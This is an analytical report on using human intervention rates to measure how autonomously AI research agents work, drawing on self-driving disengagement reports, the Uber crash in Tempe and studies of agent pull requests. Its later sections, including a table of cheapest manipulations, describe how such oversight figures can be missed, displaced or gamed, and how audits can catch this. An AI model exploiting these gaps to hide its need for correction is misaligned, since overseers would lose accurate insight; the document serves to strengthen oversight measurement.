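A company's intervention rate can fall even if its agents do the same mix of work every quarter and don't improve. People may overlook errors they should have corrected (missed interventions), or they may keep helping the agents at a time or in a form that the company doesn't count (displaced interventions). Both can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the figures.

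Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a quarter, each of which needs an intervention. Reviewers who catch 80% of them intervene 80 times. Reviewers who catch only 40% intervene 40 times. The intervention rate halves, while the number of errors that escape triples, from 20 to 60. The rate would also have halved if the agent had made half as many errors and the reviewers had stayed as careful as before:

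| | Errors | Share caught | Interventions | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Careless reviewers | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Better agent, careful reviewers | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same intervention rate, but six times as many errors escape in one as in the other. If reviewers catch a share $d$ of the errors and make no unnecessary interventions, the number needed is

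$$N = \frac{M}{d},$$

where $M$ is the number they made. A company that knows only $M$ can't tell a better agent from a tired reviewer.

### The crash in Tempe

One missed intervention is unusually well documented. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive from the car's logs and cameras.

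According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and stopped using her earlier positions after each change, so it never correctly predicted her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the test driver could take over. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact.

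The test driver was looking down at the time. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

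Her takeovers on that drive didn't reveal the problem. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was leaving autonomous mode. She took control three seconds later, noted the event on a tablet and soon switched autonomous mode back on. She didn't take over again until a fraction of a second before the crash. Anyone counting takeovers would have seen one quick response followed by 19 minutes of apparently good driving.

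She also had reasons to expect an uneventful drive. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. With fewer people watching, takeovers per mile could fall even if the software stayed the same. An AI company would take a similar risk by asking each researcher to supervise twice as many agents.

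### Automation complacency

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. According to the research the NTSB reviewed, people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. Complacency also tends to be worse in complex tasks.

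Reviewers may become less observant as agents improve, which would make the intervention rate exaggerate how fast the agents are improving. Suppose an agent's errors fall from 100 to 50 and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%. Interventions then drop from 80 to 30, or by 62.5%, although errors have dropped by only 50%. Reviewers miss 20 errors in both cases.

The NTSB doesn't quantify how steeply detection falls, and a figure from air traffic control would be a poor guide to AI research anyway. People also don't always become less active with practice. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. A company would therefore have to measure detection among its own reviewers.

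### Code that merged without human review

Public code offers some evidence of how closely people check agents. On GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, anyone can see whether a person left a review on a public pull request. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents' activity there, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 agent pull requests merged between mid-July and mid-August 2026. The sample covered only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, a rough sign of popularity.

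Two months earlier, Amplifying had found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 pull requests. Each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the rise is only slightly bigger than chance could explain. The later sample also included ZCode, an agent that wasn't on the earlier list, and people had reviewed only 13% of its pull requests. It is safer to conclude that roughly half of these merges had no recorded human review than that review was collapsing.

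Human review of agent pull requests may even have become more common over a longer period. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% by February 2026.

The evidence closest to AI research comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, including 179 AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The share for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk using automation fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

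By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of the early 2024 level on AI pull requests and to 46% on the others. This could mean that the code had improved or that people were reading it less carefully, and we can't tell which from the number of comments.

Differences between agents are just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that people had requested changes or made them themselves in only 56. These included 29 of the 49 pull requests by GitHub Copilot but only 1 of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. The gap may reflect how often people reviewed each agent's work rather than how much help it needed. In Amplifying's later sample, people reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's pull requests and 32% of Codex's. Codex users may also have fixed problems in conversation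 with the agent before opening a pull request.

An unreviewed merge is a missed intervention only if the code contained an error that someone should have corrected. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also warns that a project's maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. When people do review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

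### Remote help for driverless cars

Removing the test driver from a car ends that driver's takeovers, but people may still help the car from an office. In 2023, the New York Times reported that remote staff intervened to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to The Robot Report. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that staff assisted its cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. A spokesperson later said the cars typically drove four to five miles between remote assistance sessions, and often requested help before it was certain they would need it. Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) quotes both Vogt and the spokesperson.

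For 2019, Cruise had reported one disengagement every 12,221 miles, over 2,000 times as far. A remote assistant gives advice while the car stays in autonomous mode, so this help wouldn't have counted as a disengagement. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Cruise's cars had become worse.

Vogt also said that the cars needed help so rarely that reducing it further would save little money, and that having people review some situations was useful. An AI company could end up in the same position. If answering an agent's question takes ten seconds and occasionally prevents a disaster, the company may keep having people answer long after the agent could manage without most of the answers.

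The number of remote staff is a poor measure of how often they help. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If its cars needed help 2–4% of the time, each assistant would have been busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift. The rest would have been spare capacity for when several cars needed help at once.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). That is 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than 11 seconds per mile. If a typical request took ten seconds, the staff could have answered about one per mile by working without a pause, or one every ten miles if they were busy a tenth of the time. The staffing figures therefore put an upper limit on how much help the cars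 received, but don't show how far below it the actual amount was. They are also out of date, because the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026).

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their remote staff stepped in. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to say. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered that the frequency "varies" (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" without a common standard.

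Waymo told Markey in a letter that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no rate. It argued that the number of requests isn't a useful measure of performance, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant answers. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo didn't answer that either.

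Remote help can also introduce errors. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. That advice would add as much to an intervention count as advice that prevented a crash.

### Where help for AI agents can go

In AI research, human help can move from corrections during a task to the instructions an agent receives before it starts. Suppose a researcher corrects an agent three times for testing a model on its own training data, then adds a rule against this to a file that every agent in the company reads. The corrections stop, but the agent might still make the mistake without the rule. If the rule took ten minutes to write and a hundred colleagues benefit, the company has saved a lot of labour. But a person still had to discover the problem, and new kinds of research will probably need new rules.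 To separate the effect of better agents from that of better instructions, the company could occasionally run a new model with last year's file.

People can also shift their help to the end of the work. In 28 of the 364 merged pull requests that *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined, a reviewer had added their own changes to the agent's code. The code's history records these changes, but a company that counts only messages to the agent would miss them, along with any repairs people make weeks after merging.

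A standing permission, such as letting an agent start any training job below a certain cost, can remove hundreds of approvals from a count. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track lists of their AI systems' permissions, which they consider one of the easier ways to start measuring oversight. Readers could then check whether approvals fell when permissions broadened.

Finally, another AI may do the correcting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent pull requests, about 39% of which had a recorded review. Agents were the only reviewers for 7,625 of them, more than half of those with a recorded review. People helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

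If an AI reviewer catches errors as well as a person would, the fall in human interventions reflects a real gain in autonomy. The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, developers merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Part of the gap may be because people chose to review the more promising pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. AI reviewers are improving quickly, so a company should test the ones it uses.

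Counting all the hours people spend helping agents would catch much of this displaced work. Suppose a team spends 5 hours on instructions, 40 on interventions and 10 on rework in one quarter, then 18, 15 and 20 in the next. Intervention time falls by more than 60%, but the total falls only from 55 hours to 53. The total would still omit errors that nobody noticed.

### Estimating how many interventions the work needed

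Chan and colleagues point out that there is little data on how often AI errors escape human review. They propose that companies look back at how effective their oversight was, and they rate this as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend. Four checks could provide the data, and each misses different errors.

The most direct check is to have experts re-review a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors, each in a different task out of 1,000, and careless reviewers catch 40. That leaves 960 tasks without an intervention, 60 of which contain an error. Experts who re-review 200 of the 960 should find 12 or 13 errors, which implies a total of about 60, with a margin of error of about 30 either way. A sample of this size is usually enough to distinguish 60 missed errors from 20, but not from 50. At an hour per task, each quarterly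 check would take 200 hours of expert time.

The sample must be random. Uber's managers could watch video of their test drivers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 who had broken the company's rule against using phones. But they rarely checked, and usually only after someone had reported a driver. Nobody had reported the driver in Tempe, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had looked at her recordings before the crash. Tesla's letter to Markey describes random audits of requests for remote help. These audits can show whether staff responded correctly, but they can't find cases in which a car should have asked for help and didn't.

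Experts miss errors too. If they catch only 80%, the estimate in the example would be 48 escaped errors instead of 60. The company could measure the experts' catch rate by also giving them the original versions of the 40 tasks that reviewers had corrected, without telling them which ones they were. If the experts found 32 of the 40 known errors, the company would divide 48 by 0.8 and get 60. The corrected estimate is probably still too low, because errors that escaped the first reviewers are likely to be harder to find than the ones they caught.

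A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate with less effort by inserting known errors into the work they check. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 inserted errors, their detection rate is 40%, so their 40 genuine interventions imply that the work needed about 100. With only 50 inserted errors, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 75 to 150. Most of the effort goes into writing believable errors, reviewing them and making sure that none gets into a real model or codebase.

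Inserting errors also measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to insert. It is easy to add a wrong sign to a formula but hard to add a subtly misguided research plan. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention, particularly because the inserted errors make failures more common. That would improve the work, but the measured detection rate would then be an overestimate for teams that don't run the test.

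Tracing defects that surface later takes even less work, because companies already keep bug reports and records of who reviewed each change. They can compare defect rates for work reviewed by people, by AI or not at all. The results take months to arrive, and the comparison can easily mislead. If people mostly review risky changes and let typo fixes through, the reviewed work may have more defects even though review helps. Comparing changes of similar size and type reduces this problem. The method also misses errors that never cause a visible failure, such as an unfair comparison between two training methods, which may mislead researchers for years.

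The company can estimate how many of the interventions people made were unnecessary, which these three checks don't show, by withholding help at random in low-stakes tasks. Whenever a supervisor wants to intervene in one, a computer randomly allows or blocks the intervention. Suppose this happens in 100 tasks, and the agent succeeds in 45 of the 50 with help and 35 of the 50 without it. Help raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 90%, so only about one in five of these interventions turned a failure into a success. The margin of error is about 15 points, and some of the other interventions may still have saved time or improved the result.

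If the company withholds help, some tasks will fail that a person could have saved. It also couldn't withhold help when an agent was about to delete data or weaken a security control. It could avoid most of the harm by copying the agent's session at the moment of the intervention and letting the copy continue unaided in an isolated environment. Waymo did something similar when it replayed its drivers' takeovers in simulation. This takes extra computing time, and a copied agent can't ask real colleagues for information or use a live cluster. Withholding help also misses any error that the supervisor never noticed, because the random choice comes only after someone has decided to step in.

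## Reporting incentives, gaming and audit

Tired reviewers and unrecorded repairs can lower an intervention rate by accident. Once a company publishes the rate, some people also have reasons to lower it deliberately. Self-driving companies had a similar incentive with California's disengagement reports, which they knew journalists, investors and rivals would read.

### League tables and the companies' objections

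Journalists ranked the companies each year, although the DMV warned against it. For 2018, Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Fares Best in Self-Driving Vehicle Disengagement Report* put Waymo first with over 11,000 miles per disengagement, Cruise second with about 5,000, and Apple last with 1.1. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* called the reports one of the few metrics for comparing the industry's leaders.

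A ranking by miles per disengagement can favor a company that hardly tests. According to Claims Journal, Tesla reported a single autonomous drive in California in 2019, a 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. By that measure, Tesla beats Waymo, which averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement. But 12 miles without a disengagement only shows, with 95% confidence, that the car disengages less than once every 4 miles on average.

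Waymo's opinion of the measure changed over three years. In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), Waymo cited its lower rate as "a marked improvement" in its technology. Waymo (2019) announced that the rate had halved again and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better", although it also asked readers to consider other data. In February 2020, the company posted on Twitter that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do.

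By then, Waymo had lost most of its lead over Cruise. It drove more than twice as far as Cruise between disengagements in 2018, but only 8% farther in 2019. The timing of its objection therefore looks convenient, though the objection could still be right.

Cruise's criticism of the metric is harder to attribute to poor results, because its miles per disengagement rose by 134% in 2019. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of whether a car was ready for commercial service. He argued that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car would have coped. In the same post, quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he accused companies of keeping disengagements down by choosing demonstration routes without many cyclists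 or pedestrians and limiting the manoeuvres their cars attempted, but he named no company and gave no evidence.

Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, objected that the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement and that companies kept moving to harder environments. In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Urmson (2020) proposed judging Aurora by whether it repeated old mistakes, mastered harder manoeuvres and passed simulated tests based on real takeovers. These are sensible engineering goals, but Aurora wrote and scored the tests itself, which made its progress even harder for outsiders to check.

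Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but that others came across as "disingenuous". Companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but they could have supplied much of it themselves and often failed to explain in their reports what had happened.

A stronger objection is that publishing the rate can discourage useful testing. Fenwick pointed out that a test likely to cause many disengagements would make a company look less ready than its competitors, even if the test was safe and its engineers learned a lot from it. A developer writing in HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point* made a similar complaint after having to rethink how to explain the metric to investors. The developer would still use the metric inside the company to compare software versions under similar conditions.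 There, a bad result helps the engineers choose what to fix without hurting the company's public image.

The objections eventually succeeded, and California dropped the disengagement reports in 2026.

### Pressure on test drivers

In an interview with Claims Journal, Urmson said that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" for the driver. A driver who knows that each takeover counts against the company may hesitate to take control, which would lower the published rate but make the test more dangerous.

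The lower the true rate of disengagements, the fewer driver decisions it takes to distort the reported figure. Waymo drove 1.2 million miles in California in 2018 at one disengagement per 11,017 miles, or about 109 disengagements. If its drivers had not taken over on ten of those occasions, the average distance between disengagements would have risen by 10%, to about 12,100 miles.

There is little evidence that Uber discouraged its test drivers from taking over from the software. CityLab (2018) interviewed two former drivers after the crash in Tempe, who described driving the same loops for eight to ten hours with one scheduled half-hour break. One, Ryan Kelley, who was bitter about being dismissed, felt that some managers wanted drivers to skip breaks and cover more distance, although Uber never set mileage goals. Uber replied that drivers could rest as often as they needed to. Even if Kelley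 was right, the pressure was to drive farther, and neither driver said that Uber had discouraged takeovers.

Boing Boing (2018), relaying a New York Times report, describes how Uber's Arizona team prepared for a visit by the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and wanted to take him on a ride without human intervention. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving project, so the team had a clear motive to show him a clean drive, but that motive isn't evidence that they falsified one.

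4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* goes further and suggests that the team stopped the car from braking hard in emergencies so that the demonstration would feel smooth, relying on the test drivers to catch real dangers. Federal investigators did find that Uber had delayed hard braking, but the link to the demonstration is the commentator's reconstruction.

Test drivers may also take over late for reasons unrelated to a published intervention rate. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports on a team whose drivers deliberately got cars into dangerous situations and waited until the last moment to intervene, because this produced useful training data. A former manager alleges in a lawsuit that Tesla left one person to supervise 38 of these drivers, against its own limit of 15. Tesla has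 not publicly responded.

These accounts show that managers can want drivers to cover distance, give a smooth demonstration or collect training data while also relying on them to intervene. None shows a company telling drivers to hold back takeovers to improve a published rate. Researchers who supervise AI agents may face similar conflicting demands near a deadline.

### The 2018 request for clarification

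Companies could also make their reports look better by being vague about what went wrong. In 2018, the DMV told Waymo, Cruise, Baidu, Delphi, Drive.ai, Nissan, Telenav and Zoox to clarify their reports for the previous year. The reports had blamed disengagements on causes such as "hardware discrepancies" and "unwanted maneuver", according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that supported the request.

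The replies were much more informative. Waymo explained that a "perception discrepancy", one of its most common causes, meant that part of the car's sensing system had failed to detect an object correctly. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings Revealed in California DMV Reports* lists many of the failures the companies disclosed. A Waymo car missed a signal forbidding a right turn on red. Telenav's system mistook a bridge for a stopped car. Baidu's system was slow to notice a pedestrian walking into the street, and Cruise's system planned a turn into a road with fast oncoming traffic.

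The original wording gave companies room to hide embarrassing failures, and the public learned about these ones only because the regulator asked. It would still be unfair to call the wording manipulation, since an engineer may write "perception discrepancy" because colleagues know what it means.

The request didn't fix the problem for long. Two years later, Fenwick found that "perception discrepancy" was still the most common explanation and that Toyota's research institute described nearly all its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". This may be because the California DMV's blank reporting form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), let companies describe the cause in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

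The DMV could easily tell when a company had filed no report, but it had more difficulty catching a misleading one. The Robot Report noted that the reports' accuracy was always in question because companies counted their own disengagements.

### Who gains from which figure in AI

Self-driving companies nearly always wanted a low disengagement rate, but AI companies have reasons to want a low intervention rate in some settings and a high one in others.

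A low intervention rate helps companies sell agents and supports their claims about automating research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals and measures its own progress, so it has an interest in a falling intervention rate. To its credit, OpenAI also reported in the same announcement that its agents still needed significant human steering.

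A high intervention rate can help a company look cautious. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capability levels, such as being able to automate much of AI R&D. Frequent interventions would help a company argue that its models hadn't reached that level. Chan and colleagues note that evidence of AI outperforming human-AI teams could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control, while evidence of the opposite could undermine the marketing of AI agents. They also raise the possibility that governments could require a minimum level of human involvement in AI R&D. Such a rule would reward companies for adding interventions that accomplish nothing.

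Some employees have targets for using AI. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Meta wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be agent-assisted in the last quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. Google has tied AI tool use to performance reviews in some cases.

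The table gives the easiest manipulation for each motive. Nobody has shown that an AI company has used any of these manipulations on an intervention rate.

| Who gains | Preferred figure | Cheapest manipulation | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company selling agents | Low rate | Publish the narrowest definition, or only the best quarters | Broader counts don't fall, or quarters are missing |
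| Executives who have promised an automated researcher | Low rate on long tasks | Leave out abandoned tasks | The logs contain more tasks than the report |
| A company close to a safety threshold | High rate | Require routine sign-offs and count them | People approve almost everything within seconds |
| A company whose regulator wants human control | High rate | Split one correction into several messages | Interventions rise but human time doesn't |
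| A team judged on its own agents | Low rate | Close a failing session and start again with better instructions | Near-identical tasks follow abandoned ones |
| An employee with a usage target | High use of AI | Give agents trivial changes to make | Changes get smaller, or people soon reverse them |

Requiring routine sign-offs is probably the easiest way to raise the intervention rate. Suppose people correct a company's agents 100 times in 1,000 hours of work, or 0.1 times per hour. If the company then requires a sign-off every two hours and counts each one as an intervention, the rate rises to 0.6 per hour. The company appears to supervise its agents six times as closely, even though they need as much correction as before.

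Aurora's engineers dealt with this well by separating "policy" disengagements, in which drivers always took over before a manoeuvre the car hadn't yet learned, from "reactionary" ones, in which drivers disliked what the car was doing or thought it might become unsafe. An AI company could similarly count approvals separately, and also publish how often people refuse them. If people refuse 2 out of 500 requests, the approvals are weak evidence of human control.

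Restarting a session is harder to detect. Suppose agents go wrong in 30 of 100 tasks, and researchers restart those sessions with clearer instructions. A system that counts only messages sent during a task would record 130 sessions and no interventions. The researchers may not be trying to game the measure, since restarting is often quicker than correcting the agent.

Usage targets like Meta's can also distort the rate by giving engineers a reason to send corrections instead of taking over. An engineer who repairs five lines of an agent's code by hand lowers the share of code that AI wrote, while telling the agent to make the same repair keeps the share up. A company that counted only takeovers would then seem to need less human help, even if its engineers were spending longer on each repair.

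### Making the figure harder to game

The simplest protection is to settle the definition of an intervention before anyone sees the results. If the company later has to change it, it should publish the rate under both definitions for at least two quarters, so that readers can see how much of any fall came from the change. The company should choose each intervention's cause from a fixed list and add a written explanation, because the DMV's experience suggests that written explanations alone soon become vague.

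The company should also publish the counts behind the rate. Waymo's figures imply that its disengagements rose from about 63 in 2017 to 109 in 2018, while its miles more than tripled. The count alone would suggest that the cars had got worse, but readers need it to see how few events the rate depended on. For AI research, the counts should include the tasks that people started, finished and abandoned.

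Someone other than the team being measured should keep the logs. The software that runs the agents can record each message, approval, cancellation and manual edit automatically, and the company can prevent the team from deleting entries. The logs won't include spoken instructions, such as a researcher telling a colleague what to type. But selective reporting becomes much harder, because the team would have to change how it works to keep an intervention out of the logs.

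An outside auditor could then check two things. One is whether the log is complete. If the company's computing records contain 10,000 hours of agent work and the log covers 8,000, the auditor should ask about the other 2,000. The other is whether the labels are right. Suppose the company has wrongly labelled 2% of its sessions as free of interventions. An auditor who reads 150 of these supposedly untouched sessions, drawn at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors, since

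$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95.$$

The auditor has to choose the sample. Vogt made a similar suggestion for self-driving cars, arguing that regulators could learn more by reviewing large amounts of raw video than by counting disengagements. The equivalent for AI agents would be reading complete transcripts, which are easier to search than video.

Publishing a second figure that gets worse when people game the first also helps. If a team holds back interventions, more errors should reach finished work, so a company could report an estimate of these errors next to its intervention rate. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that no single measure of AI R&D automation is reliable, but that several can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

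Nobody's pay, promotion or performance review should depend on the intervention rate. A company can follow this rule for its staff, but it can't remove every incentive to distort the rate. Customers will still prefer agents that need little help, and a safety framework may still require expensive safeguards for more autonomous agents. The intervention rate alone should therefore not determine whether a company has crossed a safety threshold.

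Companies have reasonable objections to publishing all this. A rate for each phase of research would show competitors what a company's agents can do and where the company is struggling. Chan and colleagues consider information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions highly sensitive, because it probably reveals a company's strategy. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Companies could report intervention counts the same way. Industry totals would still reveal some information, however. With only three companies in the total, each could subtract its own figures and learn the sum of the other two. One large company could also dominate the total, as Waymo did in California in 2016.

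A log of interventions also shows how each researcher works, and staff worry that someone who corrects agents more often than colleagues do may look slow or stubborn. The company could remove names before anyone outside the logging team sees the data, and report only on groups large enough to hide individuals. If staff still think managers will use the logs against them, they will probably make their corrections where the software doesn't record them.

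Auditing also costs money. Reading 150 session transcripts at an hour each would take one person almost four weeks each quarter. A company running thousands of agents could afford that, but it would burden a small laboratory, so a rule might reasonably apply only to the largest developers.

Companies could also avoid a local rule by moving. Arizona and Florida became centres for testing self-driving cars partly because neither state required these disclosures, according to Claims Journal. AI agents can run in any data centre, so a reporting duty should depend on who controls the research rather than where the computers are.

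### What companies have to disclose

As of December 2026, the main American and European rules do not appear to require AI companies to report how often people intervene in their agents' research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law therefore covers internal research automation when it could contribute to a catastrophe, but a company can comply by describing the risk in words, without counting human interventions.

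The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside the law. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for companies, when they look for serious risks, to consider whether a model could automate AI R&D. That question concerns what the model can do, so a company could answer it without reporting how much its researchers let the model do alone.

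The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the auditors will examine research automation. An auditor could confirm that a company's approval steps exist and work without learning how often people correct an agent.

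OpenAI called for a stronger duty in its September announcement, which said that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. OpenAI promised to keep publishing its own measurements even without such a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. It didn't propose a measure for every company to use. If a law left that choice open, one company could publish its intervention rate and another its agents' running time, and readers couldn't compare them.

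## Reading the figures that AI companies have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a figure on how much human help their agents need, though no law seems to require them to. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures come from real work, but each company chose its own definition and unit.

### Anthropic's interventions per session

Anthropic reported that its staff's interventions per Claude Code session fell 39%, from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Anthropic concluded that its staff were getting better results while stepping in less often.

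Claude sorted the sessions by complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic reported only that the success rate on the hardest tasks had doubled. That could mean a rise from 10% to 20%, which would leave the agent failing at most hard tasks, or from 45% to 90%, which would make it fairly dependable.

The two results also cover different sessions, because the intervention figure averages all levels of complexity. Suppose a tenth of sessions involve the hardest tasks. In August, these sessions take 9 interventions each and the others take 5, for an average of 5.4. In December, the hardest take 15 and the others take 2, for an average of 3.3. The averages in this example match Anthropic's, but people help much more with the hardest tasks, which might be why more of those tasks succeed. An average for each level would show whether this happened.

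Anthropic's post also doesn't define an intervention, so it is unclear what the company counted. Counting only interruptions would give a much lower number. An earlier Anthropic study of its staff found 4.1 human turns per session in August 2025. Experienced customers interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, and at that rate staff would have interrupted it about 0.4 times per session.

The figure of 5.4 interventions per session is higher than the number of human turns. Either Anthropic counted some acts that aren't turns, such as approvals, or the two studies used different samples of sessions.

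If approvals count as interventions, changes to staff permission settings could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it. Among customers, the share of sessions with some manual approval falls from about 80% to under 60% as people gain experience. If the same share had fallen from 80% to 60% among staff, and every intervention in August had been an approval, the average would have fallen only from 5.4 to about 4. Better agents, shorter sessions or a bigger change in settings would have to account for the rest.

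Anthropic later described the decline as a falling need to correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task, which leaves out approvals. If Anthropic used the same definition in 2025, different samples are the more likely explanation for the mismatch.

The figure also covers "internal users", who may include staff outside research, so it isn't strictly a figure for AI research. The post doesn't give the number of people or sessions, and the data are a year old. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. These came from about 235,000 people, nearly all of whom must be customers, so they can't extend the series for Anthropic's staff.

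### New and experienced users

As Anthropic's customers gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the experienced users are an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. The most experienced users had reached 750 sessions in that time, or about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily probably differ from the typical beginner in more than practice. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Anthropic could check this by comparing the early and late sessions of the same heavy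 users.

Default settings also matter. Claude Code asks for approval of every action until the user changes this, so beginners may approve each action manually only because they haven't found the setting.

Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code more often as tasks became more complex. The pattern was different for agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

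Both patterns make sense, because people don't want to approve each of a thousand steps, and a hard task gives the agent more chances to go wrong. So if a company moves its agents to longer research projects, approvals per action may fall even if the agents are no more reliable.

Claude made these classifications too. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

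### OpenAI's successful tasks

Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September post "an unusually granular picture" of research automation inside a leading company. OpenAI plotted success and intervention rates from January to July 2026, grouping tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose, but over what OpenAI calls the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

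OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", presumably an AI agent that examines the record of a session before labelling it. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its success graph that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

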